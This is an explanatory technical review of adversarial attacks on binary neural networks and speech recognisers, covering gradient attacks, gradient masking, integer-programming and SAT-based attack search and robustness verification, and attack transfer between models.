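# Adversarial Attacks on Binary Neural Networks and Speech Recognisers, and How Far They Transfer

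## Binary networks, speech recognisers and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They changed photographs by amounts a person can hardly see, and an image classifier then labelled them all as ostriches. Most later attacks targeted similar classifiers, which were full-precision networks that store their weights as floating-point numbers and return one label per picture.

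The standard attacks, which work by following slopes in a model's output, are poorly suited to two other kinds of model. In a binary neural network (BNN), the weights, and usually the activations (the values that one layer passes to the next), can only be +1 or -1. This makes the network small and fast, but its output changes in jumps, without slopes to follow. An automatic speech recognition (ASR) system, which turns recorded speech into text, does have slopes, but its output is a sentence of any length, and an attacker who wants a particular sentence has to get every word right. Researchers have therefore developed separate attacks for each kind of model, and much of the time they have also studied whether an attack made for one model works on another.

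### Gradient attacks

A classifier takes a list of numbers $x$, such as the brightness of each pixel, and returns a label. Its loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ is a score of how wrong the network with weights $\theta$ is on input $x$ when the correct label is $y$. Training changes the weights to bring the loss down. An attack leaves the weights alone and changes the input to push the loss up, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write as

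$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the input and $S$ is the set of changes the attacker may make. Usually $S$ contains every change that alters each input value by at most $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget. On an image with 256 brightness levels, scaled from 0 to 1, a budget of 1/255 lets the attacker move each pixel by one level. Some studies instead limit the number of altered pixels or the sum of the squared changes. Results under one kind of limit are weak evidence about results under another.

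The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each input value, the rate at which the loss rises as that value goes up. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), keeps only the sign of each rate and spends the whole budget in one step:

$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits measuring 28 by 28 pixels, a budget of 0.25 gave a simple linear classifier an error rate of 99.9%. Goodfellow and colleagues explain this by the way small changes add up across inputs. If a unit has $n$ inputs and its weights have average size $m$, changing every input by $\epsilon$ can shift the unit's sum by $\epsilon m n$. In an image with thousands of pixels, this shift can be large even when nobody would notice the change in any one pixel.

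Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

The projection $\Pi$ moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a few test images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. The conjecture depends on the gradient reflecting how the loss behaves nearby, which it doesn't do in a BNN.

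Both formulas describe an untargeted attack, in which any wrong output counts as a success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks an output $t$ and changes the input to lower $L(\theta, x, t)$. Targeted attacks are usually more useful for speech. Carlini and Wagner (2018) remark in *Audio Adversarial Examples* that an attacker gains little by making a recogniser write "test sentense" for "test sentence".

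Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model's weights and can compute gradients from them. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and see outputs. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ARBiBench*, call an attack score-based if it needs the model's probabilities and decision-based if it needs only the final label. An attacker can also prepare examples on a surrogate model, to which they have full access, and hope that the examples fool the real target. Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on voice systems, add a grey-box category for an attacker who knows, for example, how a system extracts its features but not its weights.

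### How a binary network computes

*Binarized Neural Networks* (Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method for training networks with binary weights and activations. Each hidden unit sums its weighted inputs, rescales the sum, and applies the function Sign, which maps negative numbers to -1 and all others, including zero, to +1.

A full-precision network typically uses 32 bits for each weight and a BNN uses one, so the weights take up a thirty-second of the memory. The arithmetic is simpler too. The product of two values that are each +1 or -1 is +1 if they agree and -1 if they differ. The logic operation XNOR makes the same comparison on single bits, so a processor can compare 32 pairs in one instruction and count the matches to get the sum without multiplying. *XNOR-Net* (Rastegari, Ordonez and colleagues, 2016) reports a 58-fold speed-up of convolution layers, though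 this figure is based on a count of high-precision operations. Courbariaux and colleagues ran their MNIST network on a graphics card 7 times faster than with unoptimised code. Two versions of it misread 0.96% and 1.40% of the digits, compared with 0.94% for a conventional network.

Binary neural networks (BNNs) are intended for cheap embedded hardware. In *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017) point out that these devices may make decisions in vehicles and robots, and that attackers can reverse-engineer them. White-box access is therefore a fairly realistic assumption.

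A BNN is only partly binary. Some designs binarise only the weights, and others multiply a layer's output by a full-precision scaling factor. More important for an attacker, the first layer takes pixels without binarising them, usually as 8-bit numbers, so small changes to the input are possible.

Ignoring the rescaling, a single neuron in that first layer might have weights (+1, -1, +1) and input (0.6, 0.5, 0.2). The sum is 0.6 - 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.3, so the neuron outputs +1. An attacker who can change each input value by at most $\epsilon$ lowers the sum most by decreasing the first and third values and increasing the second, which brings it to $0.3 - 3\epsilon$. The output flips only when $\epsilon$ exceeds 0.1, because at exactly 0.1 the sum is zero and Sign(0) is +1. With $\epsilon = 0.11$, the input becomes (0.49, 0.61, 0.09), the sum is -0.03 and the neuron outputs -1.

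FGSM can't find that move from the true gradient, even though anyone can find it by looking at the weights. A tiny change to any of the three inputs leaves the output at +1, and beyond the threshold the output stays at -1. The slope is zero on both sides and undefined at the jump, so the gradient is zero, its sign is zero, and FGSM adds nothing to the input. PGD takes many steps, but each has length zero. The zero gradient doesn't make the neuron any safer. With 784 inputs, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, a change of one brightness level per pixel could shift the sum by as much as 3.

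The same flatness would stop training, which also follows gradients. The way around it is the straight-through estimator, a stand-in slope for the sign function. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, gave that name to a simple trick: take the gradient at the neuron's output and copy it back to the neuron's sum as if the step between them were a straight line. Courbariaux and colleagues use a version with a cut-off. If $r$ is the sum, $q = \mathrm{Sign}(r)$ the output, and $g_q$ the gradient at the output, then the estimated gradient at the sum is

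$$g_r = g_q \cdot 1_{|r| \le 1}$$

where the last factor is 1 if $r$ lies between -1 and 1, and 0 otherwise. The name has never settled on one formula. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) notes that some researchers mean a plain constant slope by it and others an estimator with a probabilistic derivation, so an attack "through the straight-through estimator" isn't fully specified until its author says which.

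An attacker can use the same estimator. In the neuron above, $r$ is 0.3, inside the cut-off, so the estimator passes the gradient through and multiplies it by the weights (+1, -1, +1). FGSM then makes the same change that worked by hand. If $r$ had been 1.4, the estimator would have returned zero and given the attacker no information, although a larger budget could still flip the output. When this happens throughout a network, the BNN can look robust only because its gradients are useless to the attacker, even though adversarial examples still exist nearby. This is called gradient masking.

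### From sound to text

A speech recogniser receives a recording as a long list of numbers. DeepSpeech, the system that Carlini and Wagner attacked, takes 16,000 samples per second, each a 16-bit integer. The perturbation budget limits how much an attack may change any one sample.

In the systems that researchers have attacked most, software processes those samples before the neural network receives them. It cuts the recording into overlapping frames, usually 20 milliseconds long, and reduces each frame to a few numbers called mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs). A Fourier transform splits the frame into its frequencies. A mel filter gives more weight to the frequencies that matter in human speech, a logarithm imitates the way the ear judges loudness, and a cosine transform separates the components that carry most of the information from the rest, which the software discards. Engineers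 designed these steps by hand. A white-box attacker who wants to alter the waveform has to backpropagate the gradient through all of them.

For every frame, the network then outputs a probability for each letter, the space, and one extra symbol, the blank, written here as a hyphen. Training is difficult because transcripts have no timings. A transcript shows that someone said "hello" but not which frame holds the "e". Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) handles this by accepting any string of frame labels that reduces to the right text. Reducing a string means merging neighbouring symbols that repeat, then deleting the blanks. So "hhee-ll-lloo" first becomes "he-l-lo" and then "hello". Without the blank between the two runs of "l", the result would be "helo". *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (Tabrej, Deb and colleagues, 2025) gives "CC-A-TT" and "-C-A-T-" as two of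 the many acceptable strings for "CAT".

The probability of a text $p$ is the sum over all the strings $\pi$ that reduce to it, and the probability of each string is the product of its frame probabilities:

$$\Pr(p \mid x) = \sum_{\pi \to p} \prod_i \Pr(\pi_i \mid x)$$

The CTC loss is the negative logarithm of this sum. Training lowers the loss for the correct transcript, and a targeted attacker can lower it for a transcript they choose.

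Unlike image classifiers, speech recognisers need a further step to turn the network's probabilities into text. Suppose a recording has just two frames, and in each the network gives "a" a probability of 0.4 and the blank, written "-", 0.6. The strings "aa", "a-" and "-a" all reduce to "a", and their probabilities of 0.16, 0.24 and 0.24 add up to 0.64. The most likely single string, however, is "--", at 0.36, which reduces to an empty transcript. A greedy decoder picks the most likely symbol in each frame, so it outputs no text. A beam-search decoder, which considers several strings together, can output "a". An attacker therefore has to fool the decoder as well as the network. Many CTC systems also add a separate language model at this stage, because CTC treats each frame's label as independent of the others and so doesn't learn which letters tend to follow which.

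Attention-based recognisers such as OpenAI's Whisper, described in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), do not need frame labels. An encoder processes the recording, and a decoder writes the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with each choice depending on the tokens before it. Whisper still starts from hand-designed features, a spectrogram with 80 frequency channels computed over 25-millisecond windows.

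Researchers usually score a transcript by its word error rate (WER), which is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words actually spoken. If someone says "turn the lights off" and the recogniser writes "turn lights of", one deletion and one substitution in four words give a WER of 50%. Enough inserted words can push the figure above 100%. In *Open ASR Leaderboard*, Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025) remove punctuation, capitals and filler words before counting. As of March 2026, the best of the 86 systems on their leaderboard averaged 5.42% on short English recordings, Whisper Large v3 averaged 7.44%, and the best CTC model averaged 7.40%. CTC models are less accurate than the leaders but much faster, and developers still build them. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), for example, covers more than 1,600 languages and comes in a CTC version and a version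 with a Transformer decoder like Whisper's.

WER is an imperfect measure even of ordinary transcription. *Generative vs. Encoder Large Language Models for ASR Evaluation* (2026) criticises its strict matching, which penalises trivial differences in wording. In attack studies, a high WER against the words actually spoken shows that an untargeted attack did damage, but not whether the recogniser wrote what the attacker wanted. Carlini and Wagner counted a targeted attack as a success only if the transcript matched the chosen phrase exactly, with no misspellings.

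### Two meanings of transfer

"Transfer" has two meanings in this field. Example transfer means that an adversarial example made on one model also fools another. Szegedy and colleagues tested this on MNIST with two networks of different sizes. Examples made against a network with two hidden layers of 200 units caused a network with layers of 100 units to err 20.3% of the time, while random noise of a larger average size caused no errors. In the opposite direction the rate was 6.6%, so success in one direction doesn't guarantee success in the other. Researchers normally use "transferability" to mean example transfer. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) extends the term to models built with different learning techniques or for different tasks, but the attacker always reuses the altered input itself.

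Method transfer means that an attack procedure designed for one kind of model or task also works on another. The attacker uses the procedure to make new examples for the new model rather than reusing old ones. Carlini and Wagner adapted an optimisation attack from their earlier work on images by replacing the image classifier's loss with the CTC loss, and used it to produce adversarial recordings for DeepSpeech.

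An attack method can transfer to a new domain even when the adversarial examples it produces don't transfer between models. The Carlini and Wagner procedure crossed from images to speech, yet adversarial recordings made on one recogniser seldom fool another. An attacker with no access to the target depends on example transfer, whereas one who has the weights only needs a method that works on them.

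Image classifiers are the usual point of comparison for both binary networks and speech recognisers, partly because the field began with images. Researchers first tried FGSM and PGD on images, and in 2020 Abdullah and colleagues wrote that most of the literature on adversarial examples came from computer vision. Images are also simpler to study. The input has a fixed size, the network usually works straight from the pixels, and the output is one label from a fixed list, so it is easy to tell whether an attack succeeded. BNN researchers use the same image datasets, so they can run one attack on a binary and a full-precision network with the same images and attribute most of the difference to binarisation. Speech recognisers are harder to compare with image classifiers because the features, the handling of time, the form of the output and the decoder all differ at once. Transfer results for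 speech also differ from what image research had led people to expect. *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, by Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues, puts the transfer rate of targeted examples near 100% for image models and at roughly 0% for real-world recognisers. Transfer between image models is not always that high. In early untargeted tests on MNIST by Szegedy and colleagues, the error rate that one model's examples caused in a different model ranged from 2% to 87.1%.

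## Exact search for attacks on binary networks

A binary network's output scores are piecewise constant, which makes FGSM fail but allows a different kind of attack. The scores change only when some neuron crosses its threshold, and each neuron's output depends only on whether a weighted sum is at least zero. Problems of this form can be written as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which maximises a linear expression subject to linear equations and inequalities, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Software for solving MILPs has existed for decades, and a solver that runs to the end returns the best possible answer and a guarantee that no better one exists.

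In *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks*, Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina (2018) formulated the search for an adversarial example as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). They adapted this approach from other researchers' earlier work on full-precision networks.

### The attack as an integer program

The attacker starts with an image $x$ that a trained BNN assigns to one class, the prediction, and chooses another class, the target. If the network has $D$ hidden layers, the output scores form layer $D+1$, and the attacker wants to maximise

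$$a_{D+1,\text{target}} - a_{D+1,\text{prediction}}$$

A positive value means that the target class now scores higher than the originally predicted class. With ten classes, a third class might score higher still, but the prediction changes in either case.

The program has three sets of variables. The change to input value $j$ is $p_j$, which can be any real number within the budget. The weighted sum at neuron $j$ of layer $l$ is $a_{l,j}$. The last variable, $h_{l,j}$, is 1 if that neuron outputs +1 and 0 if it outputs -1. The attacker really chooses only $p$, because the constraints reproduce the network's own calculation and so fix everything else:

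$$a_{1,j} = \sum_{j'} w_{1,j',j}\,(x_{j'} + p_{j'})$$

$$a_{l,j} = \sum_{j'} w_{l,j',j}\,(2h_{l-1,j'} - 1) \quad \text{for } l \ge 2$$

The expression $2h - 1$ turns 0 and 1 back into -1 and +1. The rescaling step inside each layer, batch normalisation, is a fixed linear formula once training is over, so it fits in as well. The sign function is the only awkward part, and two inequalities handle it:

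$$a_{l,j} \le U_{l,j}\,h_{l,j} \qquad\qquad a_{l,j} \ge L_{l,j}\,(1 - h_{l,j})$$

Here $L$ and $U$ are lower and upper limits on the sum, computed in advance from $x$ and $\epsilon$. Constraints in which a large constant switches an inequality on or off are called "big-M" constraints. In the earlier example of a neuron with weights (+1, -1, +1) and input (0.6, 0.5, 0.2), a budget of 0.11 lets the sum range from -0.03 to 0.63. Setting $h = 1$ restricts the sum to between 0 and 0.63, and setting $h = 0$ restricts it to between -0.03 and 0, so $h$ must match the sign of the sum. When the sum is exactly zero, the inequalities allow either value of $h$, although Sign(0) is +1. This is one reason to check any attack by running it through the real network.

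The remaining constraints keep each perturbation within the budget, $-\epsilon \le p_j \le \epsilon$, and every altered pixel between 0 and 1. The formulation does not use a surrogate gradient.

The difficulty is solving time. Khalil and colleagues used Gurobi, a commercial branch-and-bound solver. Gurobi first lets each $h$ take fractional values, which gives a much easier problem called the linear relaxation. The relaxed optimum can't be lower than the true one, so it is an upper bound. The solver then picks one $h$, fixes it at 0 and at 1 in turn, computes a new bound for each case, and discards any case whose bound is no better than the best attack found so far.

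Big-M constraints make these bounds loose. Suppose a neuron in the second layer has 100 inputs, so that its sum lies between -100 and 100. A sum of -40 should force $h$ to 0. In the relaxation, the second inequality becomes $-40 \ge -100(1-h)$, which permits any $h$ up to 0.6. The neuron can then output +0.2 instead of -1. With hundreds of neurons producing such errors, the relaxed network reaches scores that the real one can't, and the solver has to split many cases before it can rule anything out.

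### The stand-in network

Gradient attacks avoid that work by using the straight-through estimator. Its cut-off version supplies the true slope of a different activation function, which returns the sum itself between -1 and 1 and the sum's sign outside that range. Khalil and colleagues ran FGSM on a stand-in network built from this function, so the attack used the stand-in's slopes rather than the BNN's.

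They plotted both networks' scores for the two classes in a small example with three hidden layers of 30 neurons, varying a single input value over a small range. The two scores related to each other quite differently in the stand-in than in the real BNN. A step that helps the attacker on the stand-in may therefore do nothing on the real network, or even harm the attack. One input to one small network can't show how often that happens, so success rates over many images are better evidence.

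### IProp

The full program soon becomes too slow to solve, so Khalil and colleagues also devised a faster method, IProp (integer propagation). It works on the real BNN but splits the full program into one small program per layer, working backwards from the output.

It begins with the last hidden layer. Writing $h_j$ for the output of neuron $j$ in that layer, now as +1 or -1, the objective is

$$\sum_j (w_{\text{target},j} - w_{\text{prediction},j})\,h_j$$

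Each neuron contributes separately, so the best output for each one can be read straight off its two weights. With three neurons it might look like this:

| Neuron | Weight to target | Weight to prediction | Difference | Ideal output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | -1 | +2 | +1 |
| 2 | +1 | +1 | 0 | either |
| 3 | -1 | +1 | -2 | -1 |

If the unaltered image produces the outputs (-1, +1, +1), the target scores -1 and the prediction scores 3, so the objective is -4. Flipping neuron 1 brings it to 0, which is a tie. Flipping neuron 3 as well brings it to +4, and the attack has worked. The ideal is easy to write down, but there may be no change to the pixels within the budget that produces it. IProp therefore approaches it in small steps:

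1. Start with no change to the image, run it through the BNN, and note which neurons in the last hidden layer already have their ideal output.
2. Pick a few of the other neurons at random. The targets for this round are the outputs that are already ideal plus the ideal outputs of the chosen few.
3. Go back one layer and solve an integer program for the pattern of +1s and -1s there that meets as many of the targets as possible. That pattern becomes the set of targets for the layer before it. Repeat until the first hidden layer has its targets.
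4. Solve one more program for a change to the pixels, within the budget, that meets as many of the first hidden layer's targets as possible.
5. Run the altered image through the real BNN. Keep the change if the objective has improved and discard it otherwise. Then go back to step 2, until time runs out or the search reaches a local optimum.

The budget appears only in step 4, so IProp can choose target patterns for the later layers that no permitted change could produce. Khalil and colleagues added two features to make this less likely. The first is the small random subset in step 2. It starts at 5% of the layer's width, or 5 neurons in a layer of 100, and halves whenever five iterations pass without an improvement. In tests against fixed sizes, this adaptive rule came first or close to first in many settings.

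The second feature is a tie-breaker in step 3. Several patterns often meet the same number of targets, so IProp chooses the one that differs in the fewest neurons from the pattern that the current best image produces. The earlier layers are likely to produce such a pattern more easily, because it is close to one they already produce. The tie-breaker has a small multiplier in the objective, so it never outweighs a target.

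Each of these small programs is as hard as the full one in the worst case, but the solver finished them in a few seconds for networks with 2 to 5 hidden layers and 100 to 500 neurons per layer. Each program covers only one layer, so the solver has far fewer cases to split.

### How far FGSM fell short

Khalil and colleagues trained BNNs on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They used eight architectures: two hidden layers of 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 neurons each, and three, four or five hidden layers of 100 neurons each. Accuracy was 90–95% on MNIST and 80–90% on Fashion-MNIST. They compared the full MILP, IProp and a form of FGSM that takes many steps, as PGD does, on 100 test images from each dataset. Every attack targeted the class with the second-highest score on the original image.

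With a budget of 0.01, about two and a half brightness levels, the solver found the best attack for every test image on the network with two layers of 100 neurons. This took 27 seconds on average, and doubling the width to 200 raised the average to 777 seconds. At larger budgets most runs hit the time limit, and the solver returned the best attack it had found by then. The paper gives this limit as 3 minutes for all methods in the description of the set-up, but as 1,800 seconds for the MILP in the results. At least the runs on the wider network must have had more than 3 minutes, since they averaged 777 seconds.

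When the solver finishes, its success rate is an upper limit, equal to the share of images on which some change within the budget could lift the second-placed class above the first. If FGSM succeeds less often, it has missed some of these changes, and its lower success rate is not evidence that the network is robust. Khalil and colleagues found that FGSM was often far below the limit, while IProp came close to it on small networks and small budgets. FGSM's shortfall is direct evidence of gradient masking, since the adversarial examples existed and the gradient attack missed them.

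On the larger networks, the best possible success rate is unknown, so the heuristics can only be compared with each other. IProp beat FGSM on nearly every network shape and budget tested. FGSM improved little after about the first 30 seconds, and IProp typically overtook it a few seconds later. But starting IProp from the result of five seconds of FGSM could raise its success rate considerably, so the approximate gradients FGSM uses carry some useful information. FGSM was the only gradient attack in the comparison, and later researchers found that a gradient attack with corrected gradients does better than IProp.

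The program treats the change to each pixel as a real number, so an attack might fail once pixel values are rounded to 256 brightness levels. Khalil and colleagues computed every attack for the network it was meant to fool, and didn't test whether the attacks also fooled other networks.

### Proving that no attack exists

A successful attack shows that an image is vulnerable at a given budget, but if FGSM or IProp fails, an adversarial example may still exist. Verification is the task of deciding whether any exists within the budget.

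An integer program can also search exactly for attacks. *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks* (Lazarus and Kochenderfer, 2021) describes the usual method, which encodes the opposite of the desired property as a constraint. The solver then looks for an input within the perturbation budget that the network misclassifies. Any such input is a counterexample, and if the solver proves that none exists, the network is robust for that image and budget. Lazarus and Kochenderfer applied the approach to MNIST networks and an aircraft collision-avoidance controller, and it ran much faster than a leading verifier did on equivalent full-precision networks.

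Verification doesn't require finding the best attack, only determining whether the largest possible lead is above zero. This suits Boolean satisfiability (SAT) solvers, which decide whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2017) gave the first exact translation of a deep neural network into such a formula.

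One of their examples shows how the real-valued parts of a BNN can be eliminated. A neuron has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each +1 or -1, and computes $y = x_1 - x_2 - 0.5$. Batch normalisation turns this into $z$, where $2z = 0.12y + 0.212$. The neuron outputs +1 if $z \ge 0$, which happens when $x_1 - x_2$ is at least about -1.27. But $x_1 - x_2$ can only be -2, 0 or 2, so the neuron outputs -1 in just one case, when $x_1 = -1$ and $x_2 = +1$. If +1 stands for true, the neuron reduces to "$x_1$ is true or $x_2$ is false". Larger neurons reduce in the same way to a rule that at least $k$ of a list of statements must be true, known as a cardinality constraint.

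For a BNN with five fully connected layers, Narodytska and colleagues could either find an adversarial change or prove that none existed for up to 95% of the images they considered. To handle larger networks, *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring* (2017) shrinks the formula by computing only once the partial sums that several neurons share. On networks with three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, the plain encoding ran out of memory, while the factored one took a little under ten minutes. Those runs tested whether some input could drive two output scores high at once, rather than robustness around an image. Some queries remained very hard for the solver, especially those near the border between possible and impossible.

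Standard SAT solvers accept only "or" clauses, so a single cardinality constraint expands into many of them. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, changed the solver to handle the constraint directly by keeping a running count for each neuron. If the constraint is "at least 60 of these 100 inputs are true", the neuron's output is settled as soon as 60 inputs are true or 41 are false, and the solver can move on to the next layer. This change alone made verification more than a hundred times faster.

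Jia and Rinard also trained the networks differently, to have more zero weights and to spread them evenly over the layers. They then produced the first exact results for convolutional BNNs under a per-pixel budget, on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Verification ran between 338 and 2,441 times faster than a leading exact verifier on full-precision networks of the same architecture, and in most cases it confirmed a similar share of images as robust. The speed depends partly on the modified training, so an ordinarily trained BNN would probably take much longer to verify.

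Proofs of robustness are also more reliable for BNNs, because sums of +1s and -1s have no rounding errors. Exact verifiers for full-precision networks generally ignore floating-point rounding errors, and Jia and Rinard cite work that constructed adversarial examples for networks that such a verifier had certified as robust.

Integer programming has partly caught up. In *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, Kim and Luedtke (2025) address the loose big-M bounds directly. They put the choice of wrong class into a single program, whereas earlier work tested one wrong class at a time and so needed nine programs for a digit. They also require each altered pixel to take one of the 256 brightness levels. They place each neuron's threshold between two values that its sum can take, which removes the ambiguity at zero.

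Their larger gain comes from finding neurons whose outputs can't change, working layer by layer from the input. Most of their tests limit the total change over all pixels (the L1 norm) instead of the change to each pixel. Since the weights are +1, -1 or 0, a first-layer sum can then change by at most that limit. If a neuron's sum is 5 and the limit is 3, the sum stays positive, so the neuron's output is fixed and the solver can replace its $h$ with a constant. Fixed neurons in one layer restrict the possible inputs to the next, which may fix more neurons there. The method also looks for pairs of neurons that can't produce some combination of outputs, such as two that can never both be +1.

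Kim and Luedtke tested nine MNIST networks with two to four hidden layers of 100 to 500 neurons, using ten images per network and a limit of one hour per case. To make the cases hard, they chose attack budgets near the most each image could withstand. Over 445 cases, the extra constraints cut the average verification time from 211.7 to 25.5 seconds (a geometric mean, which gives less weight to the slowest cases) and raised the number solved from 376 to 431. The number of branches the solver explored fell from about 9,200 to about 7.

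For the largest network, the average total change they could prove harmless rose from 0.64 with separate programs to 3.88, roughly equivalent to turning four black pixels white. With a per-pixel budget, which they tried on one network, fixing single neurons didn't help, and the constraints on pairs gave a smaller gain. This is probably because a per-pixel budget lets all 784 pixels change at once. Even a budget of 0.01 can shift a first-layer sum by almost 8, which leaves few neurons that are safe to fix.

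Kim and Luedtke describe IProp as good at finding attacks but unable to verify robustness. It complements a verifier, since finding an attack quickly can make it unnecessary to attempt a proof that would fail.

Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) note that tools in the annual competition for neural-network verification have repeatedly returned wrong answers. They built a SAT solver for BNNs that writes out each step of its proof, and a separate checker that confirms the steps. The checker has itself been proved correct, down to its machine code. In a benchmark of 960 robustness questions about BNNs, 125 had the answer "no adversarial input exists". The solver proved all 125, and the checker confirmed 124 of the proofs, compared with 77 for the best existing certified method. While building the system, Yang and colleagues also found a bug in their own solver that caused wrong deductions and would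 have been hard to find through ordinary testing.

In the other 835 cases an adversarial input did exist. Yang and colleagues argue that any trained network can be expected to have adversarial inputs, and that estimating how many is more informative. Their counter adds random constraints that each cut the set of adversarial inputs roughly in half, until few enough remain to list. If 30 are left after ten halvings, the estimate is 30 × 2¹⁰, or about 31,000. At the settings they used, the method guarantees at least an 80% probability that the estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the true number. They obtained fully checked counts for 827 of the 960 questions, compared with 41 for the earlier method.

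None of these results can be extended to large networks, which might be more robust or less robust than these small ones. The biggest network in Kim and Luedtke's study has 1,100 hidden neurons, and one of Jia and Rinard's CIFAR-10 networks classified only about 55% of test images correctly even without robustness training. Each exact answer applies to one trained network, one image and one limit on the perturbation.

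The difficulty also depends on what the attacker is allowed to do. Goyal and Dutta (2026), in *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, study an attacker who covers part of the image. If the patch has to be a uniform colour, the network's output is piecewise constant in that colour value, and they show that a checker can determine whether an attack exists in time polynomial in the network's size. This shortcut is not available when the attacker can change every pixel separately.

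### Ising machines

Two studies from 2026 run the search on special-purpose hardware. An Ising machine looks for a low-energy arrangement of many two-valued "spins", where each pair raises or lowers the energy depending on whether the two agree. An equivalent problem is quadratic unconstrained binary optimisation (QUBO), which chooses a list $q$ of zeros and ones to minimise $q^\top Q q$ for a given table of numbers $Q$.

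A QUBO has no constraints, so the network's calculation has to enter as penalties. Singh, Saeedi and Zhang (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks*, show how. For a neuron with three inputs, each 0 or 1 after multiplication by its weight, they introduce a helper bit $a$ and require

$$2q_y + a = q_1 + q_2 + q_3$$

The equation forces the output $q_y$ to be 1 if two or three inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Squaring the difference between its two sides gives a penalty that is zero only when the neuron behaves correctly. Singh and colleagues minimise the sum of all these penalties plus the number of flipped pixels. A solution whose penalties are all zero is a working adversarial example.

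Their networks are tiny. The ten-class versions have seven hidden neurons and an accuracy of 41–66% on black-and-white MNIST digits. Even so, the full-size images led to a QUBO with 2,235 variables and more than a million constraints. The attacker could flip up to 128 pixels in that case, enough to redraw a digit, so it isn't surprising that adversarial examples turned up. For the hardware tests, Singh and colleagues used a still simpler two-class network with three hidden layers and three hidden units, and allowed 15 flipped pixels:

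| Solver | Constraints satisfied (of 1,273) | Total time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 1,273 | 61.4 |
| Simulated annealing (software) | 1,273 | 3.6 |
| Fujitsu digital annealer | 1,273 | 0.37 |
| D-Wave quantum annealer | 356 | 0.72 |

The digital annealer was about 168 times faster than Gurobi on this one problem. But Kim and Luedtke used Gurobi to verify networks with hundreds of neurons in less time than it needed here. Much of the gap may therefore come from giving Gurobi the problem as a QUBO, a form that suits the annealers. The quantum annealer did badly because each of its qubits connects to only a few others, while this QUBO links most variables to one another.

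In *Scalable Digital Compute-in-Memory Ising Machines for Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks*, Vadlamani, Singh and colleagues (2026) accept whatever low-energy arrangement the Ising machine returns, rather than requiring a perfect solution. They identify the flipped pixels and run the altered image through the BNN to see whether the label changes. Between 53 and 1,510 of 2,000 simulated runs produced a working attack, depending on the network and the class. Ordinary simulated annealing produced between 197 and 1,110, and did better on four of the six problems.

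Annealers of this kind can show that a network isn't robust, but they can't prove that it is, because they give no bound on what they have missed. They are therefore more like IProp than a SAT solver, even though both studies use the term verification. The networks are also poor test cases. The smallest one in the study by Vadlamani and colleagues has an accuracy of 16% at telling 0 from 1, so reversing its answers would make it much more accurate. Their largest problem has 1,066 spins and took 20.29 seconds on a conventional processor. They project a time of 114 milliseconds for their own design from an earlier chip, assuming 8-bit precision, but the attack counts come from simulations at higher precision.

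## Gradient attacks on binary networks and the appearance of robustness

Exact search can determine whether a small BNN withstands every input change up to a given size, but it is mostly infeasible for networks large enough to classify photographs well. Researchers rely on gradient attacks to test those larger networks, and early results made binary networks look unusually hard to fool.

### The case that binarisation protects

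Galloway and colleagues had several reasons to expect this. Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed adversarial examples to the nearly linear response of ordinary networks, whereas a BNN responds in jumps. Restricting a BNN's weights to two values also works against overfitting. Finally, Galloway and colleagues suspected that the difficulty of training BNNs would carry over to iterative attacks, since training and attack both depend on estimated gradients.

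They trained three versions of a small convolutional network on MNIST. One was an ordinary full-precision network and one had binary weights and activations in its hidden layers. The last was the same binary network with a small learned multiplier in each hidden layer, to offset the large values that binarisation produces. They also varied the number of filters in the first layer. With a budget of 0.3, FGSM left these accuracies, averaged over four training runs:

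| Network | 64 filters | 128 filters | 256 filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-precision | 22% | 18% | 17% |
| Plain binary | 59% | 70% | 78% |
| Binary with learned multiplier | 15% | 11% | 16% |

The plain binary network did far better than the full-precision one, and its lead grew with size. It was only slightly less accurate on unaltered digits, misreading about 2% instead of 1%. But the networks in the bottom row were also binary, and FGSM damaged them as badly as it damaged the full-precision ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that binary values protect a network.

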